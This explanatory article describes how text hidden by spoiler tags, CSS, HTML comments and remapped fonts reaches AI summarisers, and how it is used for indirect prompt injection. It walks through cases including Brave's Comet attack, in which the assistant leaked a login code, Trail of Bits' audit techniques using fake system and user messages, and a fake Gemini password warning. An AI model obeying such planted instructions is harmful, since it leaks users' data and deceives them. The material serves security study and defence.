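# Text hidden behind spoiler tags, collapsed sections and CSS, and its use to manipulate AI summarisers

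## What a reader sees and what a summariser receives

Web pages, forum posts and emails often contain more text than they display. Some of it appears only after a click, and some never appears on screen, either because the author's styling hides it or because browsers do not show that part of the file. A summariser, an AI tool that produces a shorter account of a page, email or document, may receive the hidden text along with the visible text. Whoever wrote the hidden text then has some influence over the summary.

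A forum thread about whether a certain tent leaks might have eleven answers, one of which shows only as a grey bar because its author put it inside a spoiler tag, the markup that forums and chat services offer for hiding text until the reader clicks it. When a visitor presses "summarise", the summariser receives the hidden answer as text that looks much like the rest of the thread. The summary may then report a recall if the hidden answer contains a claim that the manufacturer recalled the tent last spring, or recommend another brand if it contains an instruction to do so. The visitor, who saw only a grey bar, has no reason to connect it with either result.

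In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib showed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a Reddit comment hidden behind a spoiler tag could redirect Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, when its user had asked only for a summary.

### From code to screen

When a browser requests a page, the server sends response headers (short technical lines about the file, such as its type and length) and then the page's code, mostly HTML. The browser uses the code to build the DOM, a tree that holds every element of the page and the text inside it. CSS, the style language, sets how those elements are displayed, including their colour, their size and whether they appear at all. The browser then renders the page by working out where everything goes and drawing it. An element can be in the DOM with all its text and still not be visible on the rendered page.

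A summariser uses a language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text and generates more text in response. The tool's developers choose whether the model receives the page's raw code, text extracted from that code, a structured snapshot or a screenshot of the displayed page. That choice largely determines how much hidden text reaches the model.

### Three classes of hidden text

Click-to-reveal text is the mildest case. People put film endings and puzzle solutions behind spoiler tags, and site owners fold FAQ answers into collapsed sections that open when the reader clicks a heading or button. The bar or heading shows that something is there, and a careful reader can uncover all of it. But someone who asks for a summary of a long thread is trying to avoid reading it, and is unlikely to open each masked comment to check what the summariser was given.

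Concealed text is in the body of the page, but its author has styled it so that an ordinary reader never sees it and gets no sign that it is there. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) presents a detector for hidden prompts, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 1.2 billion web addresses. The two papers list largely the same methods of concealment, nearly all of which also have legitimate uses.

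| Method | What the style rule does | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| No display | Takes the element out of the layout, or leaves a blank gap where it would stand | Closed menus, unopened FAQ answers |
| Tiny or clipped box | Shrinks the element to about a pixel, or cuts away its visible area | Labels for screen readers |
| Colour, opacity or font size | Matches the letters to their background, makes them transparent or shrinks them to almost nothing | Fade-in effects |
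| Off-screen position | Pushes the element far outside the window | Links that let keyboard users skip a menu |
| Layering | Puts a picture or panel on top of the text | Pop-up notices |

Designers who want a screen reader to say "search" at a magnifying-glass icon often put the word in a clipped box one pixel wide. An attacker could hide an instruction in the same kind of box, and the style rule would look no different. Concealed text and click-to-reveal text sometimes share a style rule too, since many sites remove an unopened FAQ answer from the layout just as an attacker would remove an instruction, but provide a button to show it.

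Text classed as hidden can also include text that people can read. Khodayari and colleagues counted text as non-visible when its contrast ratio with the background fell below 4.5. Medium-grey text on white, which people read every day, can fall below that threshold.

A careful reader can expose white text on a white background by selecting the whole page with the mouse, because the highlight changes the background. Selecting the page does not reveal an element that the browser has left out of the layout. To find that, the reader has to open the page source or the browser's developer tools, and would need a reason to look.

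Other file formats can hide text too. In a PDF, Murray notes, text can sit on a layer that the author has switched off, or outside the visible area of the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for hidden prompts in PDF files, mentions a more unusual method, in which an attacker alters how a font maps characters to letter shapes so that the text software extracts differs from the text on screen. The reader sees a normal sentence, with no blank space or faint marks to arouse suspicion, while the summariser receives a different one.

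Non-rendered text needs no styling to hide it, because it sits in parts of a page that browsers do not display. Developers leave notes in HTML comments. Metadata supplies the description shown in search results and link previews, and response headers tell the browser how to handle the file. Anyone who opens the page source can read the comments and metadata, but the headers appear only in the network panel of the developer tools.

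Most hidden text has nothing to do with AI. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined the READMEs, or introductory pages, of the two million most-starred projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. These pages contained well over 80,000 HTML comments, of which 105 addressed an AI system. That is fewer than one in 800, so the presence of a comment alone is almost no evidence of an attack.

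### Instructions and false claims

Hidden text can distort a summary in two ways. One is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody places instructions in outside content so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user's. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named the technique in *More than you've asked for* (2023) to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, in which the user types the malicious instruction. Visible instructions in outside content also count as indirect prompt injection, though a reader might notice them.

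Hidden text can also manipulate a summary by making a false claim rather than giving an instruction. The summariser includes the claim because it is designed to report what the page contains.

In December 2024 the Guardian tested ChatGPT's search feature with both hidden instructions and hidden fake reviews. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the testers built a page that looked like a set of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera rated on it. The Guardian, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, reported that when the hidden text included an instruction to return a favourable review, the answer was always entirely positive, even with negative reviews on the page. In another test, the hidden text consisted of glowing fake reviews without any instructions, and these also influenced the summary. This second result comes from a single test,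 so it shows that hidden reviews can influence a summary without instructions but gives little evidence of how often they do.

Many real cases mix the two. Kevin Roose, a New York Times writer whom chatbots had been describing unkindly, added invisible white text to his website in 2024. According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, the text asked AI models to portray him favourably and claimed that he had won a Nobel Peace Prize for building orphanages on the moon. Within days chatbots were praising him. Roose did not rule out coincidence, and the praise could have come from the instructions or from flattering material the chatbots had found. The orphanage claim was a better test because no chatbot would pick it up from honest coverage. If it surfaced in an answer, the hidden text would be the obvious source.

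The distinction matters for defence because a model that ignored every instruction in every page would still pass on the fake camera reviews. Its summary would be accurate about the text it received but wrong about the page the user believes it describes.

The line between the two routes is not always clear, and Greshake and colleagues draw it more loosely than the definition above. They count one episode as an accidental indirect injection even though the text involved contained no command. Microsoft's Bing Chat looked up a user, found a critical post he had written about it, and gave him hostile replies from then on.

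### One stream of text

A program asked to summarise a page can end up obeying instructions in it because of how developers assemble the input. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) describes a typical application as one that adds untrusted text to the end of the developer's instructions and sends the result to the model. For a summariser, the untrusted text is the page, and the model generates its answer from the whole sequence.

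In older kinds of software, a programmer can pass a customer's name to a database as a value, and the database will store it without running it as a command, whatever the name contains. Language models have no equivalent way to separate data from instructions. The user's request and the web page are both natural language, and they share one context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Greshake and colleagues compare having a model process untrusted text to running someone else's code.

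Developers mark the boundary between the page and the user's instructions by putting delimiters around the page, labelling it as tool output rather than the user's words, and adding warnings not to follow anything inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices but not a hard security boundary, because the model receives the labels as more input and must have learned to follow them.

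Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) offer an explanation of why that learning fails in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which role label a passage carried. The training passages were identical under every label, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When a passage's style and label then disagreed, the classifiers mostly followed the style. They classified text that sounded like a user as the user's words even when it was labelled as tool output. If this explanation is right, a planted sentence only has to sound like a user's request to be mistaken for one. This is easy because the genuine request next to it is usually one short line of ordinary English.

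A summariser that receives an instruction in a page's text does not necessarily follow it. In trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models asked to summarise a page mostly did so and ignored the instruction in it.

### Origins

People were hiding text from readers to influence machines long before language models existed. *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024), an essay by Judith Donath and Bruce Schneier on Schneier on Security, recounts that early search engines ranked pages by their keywords, and spammers soon stuffed pages with invisible ones so that their sites would appear in unrelated searches. Searchers who landed on such a page could see that it had nothing to do with their query, but someone who reads only a summary doesn't see the page at all.

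In a paper first released in February 2023, Greshake and colleagues described a small chat application they had built on a GPT-3 model, with a search tool that returned prepared pages. In one scenario, a user asked about Albert Einstein, and the application fetched a Wikipedia article with an instruction in a comment that visitors would not see. The instruction, to drop the question and search for a meaningless keyword, took up 34 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the middle of a 1,865-token context. That search returned a second, longer instruction, and the assistant began answering like a pirate. The scenario was a mock-up, and the team did not edit any real Wikipedia page.

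They then tested Bing Chat itself, which could run in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and read the open page. By putting instructions in HTML comments in files on their own computers, they got it to give deliberately wrong summaries and to deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They also instructed it to use nothing from the New York Times. When asked for American headlines, it left the paper out of its summary but still listed it among its links. In most cases, it kept following the injected instruction for the rest of the conversation. The team did not measure success rates, so the tests show only that such manipulation is possible, although they noted that the prompts often worked on the first attempt.

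In March 2023, the computer scientist Mark Riedl hid a note on his academic profile by making its letters as white as the page behind them. He used it to ask Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing did. Murray credits Riedl with being the first to identify hidden prompts in documents as a threat, though the Wikipedia scenario is a month older. Riedl's contribution was to use a hidden prompt on a public page, against a product anyone could query.

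Willison explains that Bing read pages from its search results and added their text to the prompt, so a new note could change an answer without any retraining. This fits the trick better than Donath and Schneier's description of it as a manipulation of training data. For the same reason, the effect can disappear quickly. By April 2024, Bing no longer called Riedl a time-travel expert, Schneier on Security reported. Microsoft also added a warning to its guidelines for website owners that pages attempting prompt injection could be demoted in its search results or removed from them, according to Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines*.

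## How hidden text survives the conversion of a page into model input

A page representation is the form in which a page reaches the model. A small invented page shows which hidden words each representation keeps and which legitimate words it drops.

### One page, ten sentences

Suppose a village film club keeps a small web page. A visitor who opens it can read one sentence, "The film club meets on Tuesday." Under it, a dark bar covers a spoiler, "The butler did it." Then comes a collapsed section headed "Parking", still closed, which contains "Park behind the church." The page also holds seven sentences that no visitor would notice:

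- "Tickets cost four pounds" carries the style rule `display:none`. The browser makes no box for it, and the text below moves up to fill the space.
- "Dogs are welcome" carries `visibility:hidden`. The browser makes a box and reserves the space, but draws nothing in it.
- "Bring a cushion" has an opacity of zero, so the browser lays it out normally and paints it fully transparent.
- "The hall is cold" has a font size of zero. The letters keep their place in the line but take up no room.
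- "The projector is old" is in white letters on a white background.
- "The side door sticks" sits 9,999 pixels to the left of the window.
- "Change the date in June" is an HTML comment. The browser stores it in the DOM as a comment, separate from the page's text.

The visitor can therefore read one sentence on arrival and three after two clicks. A summariser given only the text its user could see would receive either that one sentence or those three.

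### Raw code and stripped text

The simplest representation of a page is the raw HTML that the server sent, which contains all ten sentences. Khodayari and colleagues also gave models the raw response, which adds the response headers. Of their four representations, only the raw response would include an eleventh sentence if the film club had put one in a header.

Raw code can include cues that text is hidden. The rule `display:none` may appear right beside "Tickets cost four pounds", and comment markers surround the note about June. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that such cues help explain why models followed planted instructions less often in code than in plain text. But if the club keeps its style rules in a separate file, as many sites do, the code around the ticket sentence might contain only a label such as `class="note7"`, and only the other file would show what that label does.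 Raw code is also long, sometimes too long for a model's context window.

Many tools strip the code away first. BeautifulSoup, a Python library that Khodayari and colleagues used for this, reads HTML into a tree of elements and returns the text between the tags. It does not work out a layout or apply style rules, so its output doesn't show whether the ticket price or the Tuesday meeting was visible on the page. Nine of the ten sentences come through, all except the comment, which the library's text method skips by default. Since version 4.9.0, it has generally left out the contents of scripts and style sheets too, but this also depends on which parser the developer uses with it.

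A program running in a browser can get much the same result from `textContent`, a property that returns all the text stored inside an element. It too returns nine sentences and omits the comment. It also returns the contents of any script or style element in the part of the page it reads, which developers usually have to remove.

Stripping can also let through text that browsers hide by default, without any styling from the page's author. The HTML element `noscript` holds content for visitors who have turned scripts off. The default style rules suggested by WHATWG, the browser makers' group that maintains the HTML Standard, hide `noscript` whenever scripts are on, as they always are for most people. A tool that downloads the page without running scripts may treat the same text as an ordinary paragraph. Closed dialog boxes and pop-up panels are also hidden by default, and their text survives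 stripping too.

### Text as the browser renders it

Browsers offer a second property, `innerText`, that takes the display into account. MDN's developer documentation page *HTMLElement* describes the result as roughly what a user would get by selecting and copying the element. The result can still include hidden text, because the definition of "rendered" is looser than most people would expect.

WHATWG's *Semantics, structure, and APIs of HTML documents* sets out what a browser does when a program reads an element's `innerText`. The browser first checks whether the element is being rendered. If it is, the browser goes through its contents and discards text whose `visibility` value is anything other than "visible" and text that has no layout box. It then tidies the spaces, applies any rule that changes letter case, and adds line breaks between blocks. None of these steps checks the text's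 colour, opacity, size or position.

The film club's styled sentences about tickets and dogs therefore drop out, and the other four stay in. Google's *getter tests*, a file of small checks for `innerText` in an older copy of a browser test suite, confirm that transparent text is kept, since a transparent "abc" placed after "123" comes back as "123abc". The file also checks that absolutely positioned text stays in the result. Off-screen text stays too, because WHATWG counts an element as rendered if it has any layout box, even off-screen. The file has no check for text with zero font size or matching colours, but both should survive under the standard's steps.

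Under the first step of the procedure, if the element being read is not itself rendered, the browser returns all of its stored text, just as `textContent` would. WHATWG warns in a note that this "can produce surprising results". A program that reads the `innerText` of the whole film club page does not get the ticket price, but one that reads each paragraph separately does, because it reads the hidden paragraph directly. The same thing happens when a tool copies an article into a detached element, one outside the displayed page, and reads it there. Two tools that both use `innerText` can therefore send different text to the model.

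In Google's tests, an element with `visibility:hidden` returns no text, even when a program reads that element directly. If a child element sets its own visibility to `visible`, the program gets the child's text, which is correct because the child also appears on screen.

Whether clipped text survives depends on the browser. Under the test file, text should survive inside a box of zero width or height that cuts off overflow, but according to a comment in the file, Chrome skips such text. In *HTMLElement.innerText should return the content of a clipped box*, zalan (2022), a developer of WebKit, the engine behind Safari, reported a similar omission there and argued that it came from a misreading of the standard's phrase "being rendered". Omitting the text is still better for keeping hidden text out of model input, since a person can't read text in a box with no area.

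### Snapshots and screenshots

Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind users. It lists headings, links, buttons and passages of text, with their roles and names. Tools for AI agents often use a similar description because it is short and shows what can be clicked. Khodayari and colleagues produced their snapshots with Playwright, a library for controlling browsers with code.

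An accessibility tree normally leaves out elements with `display:none` or `visibility:hidden`, which designers use to hide content from everyone. It keeps off-screen text and text in one-pixel boxes, which designers use for words meant for screen readers. The tree also includes accessible names that text extraction misses, such as an image's alternative text, which browsers display only if the image fails to load. Khodayari and colleagues found instructions planted in the `alt` attribute, which holds this text.

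Playwright's snapshot is similar but not identical to the accessibility tree that a browser gives a screen reader. Khodayari and colleagues cite a GitHub discussion rather than reference documentation for the method they used. The snapshot entries in the following table are therefore the least certain, and a new version of Playwright could change them.

A screenshot comes closest to what the visitor sees. It shows the model the Tuesday sentence, the dark bar and the word "Parking". It omits the seven concealed and non-rendered sentences if the white letters match their background exactly. Murray found that software for reading text in images could pick out letters one shade away from white. A screenshot also covers only the area the tool captured, so in a long thread it may miss visible comments further down.

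| Sentence | Raw HTML | BeautifulSoup | `textContent` | `innerText` of whole page | Snapshot | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Behind a colour-masked spoiler tag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies by site | Bar only |
| In a closed collapsed section | Yes | Yes | Yes | No in current browsers | Usually no | Heading only |
| `display:none` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
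| `visibility:hidden` | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zero opacity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually yes | No |
| Zero font size | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes by the standard | Uncertain | No |
| Matching colour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes by the standard | Yes | No, if the match is exact |
| Off-screen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HTML comment | Yes | No by default | No | No | No | No |

Tools disagree in the same way about PDF files. Murray compared pdftotext, a common program for extracting text from PDFs, with ChatGPT's own handling of uploaded files. pdftotext ignored text on a switched-off layer and text outside the MediaBox, the page's outermost boundary, but ChatGPT read both. An office that checked its incoming PDFs with pdftotext would have missed text hidden in either of these ways, even though ChatGPT could read it.

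### How sites build spoilers and folded sections

HTML has no spoiler element, so each site makes its own. Authors put a passage between `>!` and `!<` on Reddit, and between two pairs of vertical bars (`||`) on Discord. The site turns the marked passage into an element with a style that masks it, typically with a solid bar, and a click changes the style. Neither company treats the resulting code as a stable interface for outsiders, and either could change it in any update. The snapshot entry for spoilers varies because a site may also tell screen readers to skip the masked words until the reader uncovers them, and a tool that follows this instruction will omit those words.

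A mask of this kind affects only how the browser paints the letters. When a site blurs a passage, the browser still takes the words from the DOM, lays them out and draws them, then blurs the resulting pixels. With a colour mask, it draws the words in a colour indistinguishable from the bar. In both cases, a click reveals the passage at once because the words are already in the page. Chaikin and Sahib's Reddit demonstration fits this explanation, since Comet could act on the masked comment without anyone uncovering it.

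A site could keep the hidden text out of the DOM until the reader clicks, and some sites may do so for sensitive material. Until then, the site would have to store the text in a script or on the server. Most developers have little reason to do this extra work for a feature meant to hide plot details.

GitHub has no spoiler tag, but it lets people use HTML's own collapsed section, the `details` element, in comments and project pages. The heading goes in a `summary` element inside it. Contributors fold long error logs into it so that a discussion stays readable.

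Browsers used to drop the contents of a closed section from the display completely. According to scottohara.me (2022), this hid them from everyone, including people using the browser's find command. Chromium, the engine behind Chrome and Edge, changed this so that a search could find a match inside a closed section. Firefox followed in version 139, after jarhar requested it in *Implement auto-expanding &lt;details&gt;*. The find command searches only what the browser already holds, so anyone can use it to check whether a passage is in the page before opening the section that hides it.

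To make such searches possible, WHATWG recommends hiding the contents with a newer style rule, `content-visibility:hidden`, instead of `display:none`. The `innerText` procedure does not mention this rule, so browser makers had to decide how `innerText` should handle it. In Firefox 101, the developer mrobinson stopped `innerText` from returning text hidden this way (*Content hidden with content-visibility*). WebKit made the same change in December 2022, after Buis (2022) proposed it in *Make innerText take content-visibility*.

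WebKit's change excluded too much text. The rule has no effect on ordinary inline elements, such as a few words marked up within a sentence, so those words stay on screen. WebKit still left them out of `innerText` until November 2024, when Nguyen (2024), in *Text content inside content-visibility*, prompted a correction. For nearly two years, a tool that relied on WebKit could lose words that visitors could read.

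Text in a collapsed section can be lost when a program reads it through `innerText`. A GitHub bug report describes this happening in ReSpec, a program for writing technical standards. To colour code examples and make them easier to read, ReSpec took each example's `innerText`, coloured the result and put it back. When the example was inside a closed `details` element, Chromium returned an empty string, so ReSpec replaced the example with nothing. Other browsers returned the text, so the examples were missing only in Chromium. A summariser that collected text this way would also lose the example, and its user would not see a blank space where the example should be.

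Another report on GitHub quotes a rule from the site's own style sheet that hid the contents of closed sections with `display:none`. The rule overrode the browser's newer method of hiding them and stopped Chrome's find command from opening the sections. The developers had added it for browsers that did not hide such contents on their own.

### Text that arrives only after a click

The film club's parking advice is in the page before anyone opens the section, but some buttons load text that was not there before. When a reader presses "Load 40 more replies" under a discussion, the browser typically sends a new request and the server returns the replies. Until then, no representation of the page includes them, so a hidden instruction among them cannot affect a summary made earlier. That summary will also miss any honest answer among them that the user wanted summarised.

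The two kinds of button can look identical on screen. The network panel in the browser's developer tools usually shows which is which, because a new request appears when the text has to come from the server. Some sites instead send the text at the start inside a script, and the page builds the visible element from it later. The raw HTML then contains the words, but stripped text probably does not, and `innerText` does not until the script has run.

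What a summariser reads also depends on when it reads the page, because scripts can change the page after it loads. A summariser that downloads the page from a company's server may get an almost empty page, while one built into the user's browser reads the page after its scripts have filled it. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page in Chrome and waited 30 seconds before checking whether planted text was visible, so that late additions had time to appear. An AI browser summarising an open tab also reads the page as its user has left it. If she has opened "Parking", the advice is now visible and `innerText` returns it. The spoiler is returned whether or not she has clicked on it.

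### Fonts that display one word and store another

*Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the font trick that *CrackedPDFs* mentions, on web pages as well as PDFs. The trick works because a computer stores each letter as a numeric code and draws it as a shape. A font file contains the shapes and a table that links each code to one of them. Web pages and PDFs can include their own fonts, so an author can supply a font whose table links the code for one letter to the shape of another.

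In the TrueType font format, the browser finds the position of a shape by adding an offset to the code:

glyph index = code + offset

Xiong and colleagues give an example in which the letter "a" has code 97 and offset 100, so its shape is at position 197. The digit "3" has code 51. To make a stored "3" look like an "a", the attacker needs an offset that also leads to 197:

97 + 100 − 51 = 146

If the offset for "3" is 146, the font displays every "3" as an "a". The file still stores a "3", so text extraction returns "3". Neighbouring codes can share one offset, so to change a single character, an attacker needs a table entry that covers only that character.

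Disguising whole words takes a little more work, because each character code in a font maps to only one shape. Making the stored word "cat" appear as "dog" requires three substitutions. A single font cannot make "noon" appear as "door", because the first "n" would have to look like a "d" and the last like an "r", but switching between two fonts in the middle of the word could. Murray built a simpler font to test his detector, in which every character was blank, so the text took up space but showed nothing.

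*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes the technique in papers used to test AI systems that review research. The stored characters formed an instruction to the reviewer, while the page displayed something dull, such as a copyright notice. The paper calls the method robust to common copy-and-paste cleaning, which removes characters such as zero-width ones. That seems right, since the stored characters are ordinary letters. However, a person who pasted the notice into a plain text editor would see the instruction, because the editor would draw the letters in its own font, though few people have a reason to copy a copyright notice.

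Xiong and colleagues tested six models from the Claude 3 and GPT-4 families, all now old. They counted an attack as successful when the hidden material appeared in the answer. In PDFs, prompts pushing a company slogan succeeded 70% of the time and those pushing a political view 63%. In web pages, the rates were 47% and 20%. The researchers suggest that complex HTML interfered with the hidden text. The four exact percentages are all multiples of one thirtieth, so each probably came from a small number of trials, and the gap between formats deserves more confidence than any single rate.

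Repeating the hidden prompt also raised its success rate, from 10% with one copy to as much as 50% with more. Slogan prompts succeeded 40% of the time near the top of a document and 20% near the bottom. These differences have little to do with the font, because a model that receives extracted text gets ordinary characters and no information about their shapes. The font hid the prompt from the person who uploaded the file, while the success rates mostly measure how those models treated a planted prompt.

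If the film club's page used a remapped font, the results in the table would no longer hold. Only the screenshot would contain the sentence the visitor reads. Raw HTML, BeautifulSoup, `textContent`, `innerText` and an ordinary snapshot would all return the stored sentence instead, and a filter that checked colour, size and position would find nothing unusual.

### No route gives the reader's three sentences

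No route gives the model exactly the text that a visitor to the film club's page could read with two clicks. Stripped text includes the parking advice and the spoiler, but also six concealed sentences. `innerText` returns six sentences, four of them concealed, and omits the parking advice, which the club wanted people to find. A screenshot contains no concealed sentences, but it omits both the parking advice and the spoiler. A typical snapshot resembles `innerText`, though its contents are less certain.

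The text routes can also omit or reorder visible text. A style sheet can insert words, such as "New!" before a heading. According to Google's tests, `innerText` should leave these out, along with anything typed into a form field. Style rules can also change the order in which items appear on screen, while `innerText` keeps the order of the code. A page could show a correction before the claim it corrects, and the model would receive the claim first.

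A developer could combine routes, for example by taking `innerText` and then removing anything transparent, tiny, off-screen or the same colour as its background. On this page, that would leave the Tuesday sentence and perhaps the butler text, depending on how the filter treats masks. The parking text would still be missing. To recover it, the tool would have to include text that the browser is not displaying, and the style rule alone may not show which of that text a button reveals.

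The tool could find that out by pressing every button, but the page's author decides what each button does. One labelled "Parking" might open a section, load an advertisement or submit a form, and a summariser that clicked it would be acting on the page before it had finished reading.

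## Demonstrations on AI browsers and email summarisers

An AI browser can click buttons, type and open pages while its user is logged in to their accounts. Hidden text that reaches the browser's model can therefore cause actions as well as false statements. Brave demonstrated this in a test of Comet.

### From a masked comment to a login code

Chaikin and Sahib, who work on security and privacy at the browser company Brave, put their instructions in a Reddit comment behind a spoiler tag. The user in their demonstration opened the post in Comet and pressed the button that summarises the current page. She did nothing after that. Comet's assistant took in the masked comment with the rest of the page and carried out the steps in it:

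1. It opened her account page at Perplexity and copied her email address.
2. It went to Perplexity's login page through a slightly altered web address. Browsers treat the altered address as a separate site, so her existing login did not apply there and the assistant could ask to sign in afresh. Perplexity then emailed her a one-time password.
3. It opened Gmail, where she was already logged in, and read the password.
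4. It posted the email address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment.

Anyone who read the reply in time could take over her Perplexity account. One-time passwords usually expire within minutes, so the attacker would have had to watch the thread. The reply was also visible to the user, who might have come across it later.

The same-origin policy in browsers normally stops one site from reading another, so a script on a Reddit page cannot read the user's Gmail, even when both are open. Chaikin and Sahib point out that the policy gives no protection here, because Comet's assistant is not a script on Reddit's page. It opens Gmail with the user's login, as the user would, so Gmail does not block it. An attacker can therefore reach the user's email with a Reddit comment in ordinary English, without exploiting a flaw in either site.

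The two researchers say the flaw arose because Comet assembled its input without separating the page's text from the user's request.

### Twenty-six days from report to publication

Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and put in a first fix two days later. Brave tested again on 28 July, found the fix incomplete and sent more details. On 11 August, it gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. The attack seemed to have stopped working by 13 August, and Brave published its findings on 20 August.

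Brave later updated the post to say that further tests had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack, and that Brave had reported it again. Willison took this to mean that somebody had defeated the fixes. Brave's wording is a little weaker, and could also mean that the fixes never covered every variant of the attack.

SQ Magazine quotes Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, as saying "This vulnerability is fixed." He also said the company had worked directly with Brave to find and repair it. PPC Land repeated the statement in a later round-up of Comet's problems. Dwyer and Brave may both have been right, if he meant the exact attack in the report and Brave meant other attacks of the same type. Those other attacks matter more to users, because an attacker can rewrite the comment.

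Brave had a commercial interest in the test. It makes a competing browser with its own assistant, Leo, and was building a version of Leo that could act on web pages. It found the flaw while comparing its work with rival products. The Decoder's *Brave discovers a security flaw in Perplexity’s Comet browser* notes that Leo faces similar problems. Brave's interest probably affected which product it tested and how prominently it publicised the result. Its post also recommends safeguards that match the design it was promoting. This interest is a poor reason to doubt the flaw, which Perplexity acknowledged within two days.

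In October 2025, ActiveFence's *Perplexing* (2025) described hidden prompts that made Comet display phishing links. Perplexity raised the finding's severity rating after ActiveFence published it. Brave's follow-up used images instead of page text. Comet lets users paste in screenshots, and Willison (2025) describes Brave's demonstration as a classic prompt injection carried by text in an image. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib called indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

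### An audit before the launch

Months earlier, before launching Comet, Perplexity had hired the security consultancy Trail of Bits to test for the same weakness. Trail of Bits audited the browser's AI features in April 2025 and published its findings ten months later in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026).

The auditors first mapped how data could move between the user's computer, which held the browser profile, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which ran the chat and the assistant. The assistant's tools could fetch a web address, control the browser and search its history, and each tool let data pass between the computer and the servers. An attacker who could steer the assistant could use these tools to extract private data.

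They then built pages to test this. All of their attacks had the same trigger and the same aim: a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the contents of her Gmail to the attacker's server. The auditors used four techniques, often in combination:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The page gave directions for summarising it, for example that the assistant first had to collect its text in pieces from other addresses.
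- **Fake security mechanisms.** The page presented a check, such as a CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots), that the assistant supposedly had to complete.
- **Fake system instructions.** The layout of a passage imitated a notice from the assistant's developers.
- **Fake user requests.** The layout of a passage imitated a new message from the user.

The first technique used a summary request to steal a user's emails. The assistant was told to summarise an article split into three pieces, so it fetched each one. One of the addresses redirected the browser to Gmail, where the assistant collected the emails as if they were part of the article. It then put them into the next web address it opened, which belonged to the attacker. No step looked much like theft, because the assistant was following what it took to be directions for the summary.

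Another attack used two pages. The first contained a fake message in which the user appeared to apologise for picking the wrong page, send the assistant to the second and authorise it to share personal information there. The second page contained a request for the emails. The success of this attack and of the fake system notices fits Ye and colleagues' role-confusion explanation, that a model identifies the speaker more by a passage's style than by its label.

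In the Trail of Bits audit of Comet, the assistant acted on a threatening fake system notice that contained three accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the notice as fraudulent and did not act on it. Trail of Bits concluded that the attack needed the typos. It may be right, but its account does not include the number of runs, and the difference could be chance if the assistant complies only some of the time. Either way, a tester who had tried only the correctly spelled version might have reported that Comet was safe from this attack.

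The only evidence of what Perplexity fixed is one sentence from Kyle Polley, its security lead, who says the audit helped the company find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits doesn't list the fixes or give results from a second test. Three months after the audit, Brave used a different text to get from a summary request to a Gmail inbox. Perplexity may well have closed every gap the auditors showed it, but others of the same type evidently remained.

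### What the spoiler tag contributed

The auditors do not describe hiding any of their text, and their attacks worked. This bears on Brave's test, where the spoiler tag got much of the attention. Comet's model would have received the comment without the tag too. Chaikin and Sahib report no run with the comment visible, so their test cannot separate the effect of the tag from that of the instructions. The tag probably made no difference to the model.

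The spoiler tag would have affected human readers, mainly those other than the victim. A visible comment telling an AI assistant to open Gmail and copy out a password would draw mockery and complaints, and then a moderator's attention. A grey bar looks ordinary in a thread about a film, and people who click on it expect a plot detail. The tag could therefore keep the comment online for longer, exposing more summarisers to it.

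Spoiler tags are also available to people who do not control the site. A page's owner can hide text by making it white, moving it off-screen or putting it in an HTML comment. A Reddit commenter cannot write style rules, but anyone with an account can type the characters that mark a spoiler. This makes the case more worrying than a trap on an attacker's own website, because the attacker does not have to persuade Reddit's existing readers to visit.

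Stripping masked passages from the model's input would have blocked the instructions in Brave's comment, but it would have done little about the weakness they exposed. The attacker could post the same instructions unmasked at the bottom of a thread too long for anyone to finish. The filter would also remove genuine spoilers from the summary.

### A false warning in Gmail

Unlike forum commenters, email senders write their message's HTML, including its style rules, and choose who receives it.

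*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an attack that a researcher submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's programme that pays for reports of flaws in AI products. An email contained an instruction in white, zero-size text, inside tags that made it look like a message from an administrator. When the recipient asked Gemini, Google's assistant in Gmail, for a summary, Gemini added a warning at the end that somebody had compromised her password and that she should ring a certain number. The email needed no link or attachment, which a spam filter might catch.

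This attack is milder than the one on Comet because Gemini took no action in the recipient's accounts, and it succeeds only if the recipient makes the call. But the warning appears in Google's own panel, beside a summary that may otherwise be accurate, and people might expect Google to show a warning about a Gmail password there.

Figueroa attributes the success partly to the administrator tags, which he believes Gemini treated as higher priority. This remains a guess, because he reports no comparison with a version that lacked them. He also doesn't say how many times he ran the test. However, two other people got similar results from the same shipped product, which is stronger evidence than a few more runs by Figueroa would have been.

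A reporter for the Australian publication Information Age got Gemini to include a web link in the false warning, and described the test in Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*. The attack also worked in the summaries that Gmail generates automatically for longer threads, so a recipient might see the warning without pressing anything.

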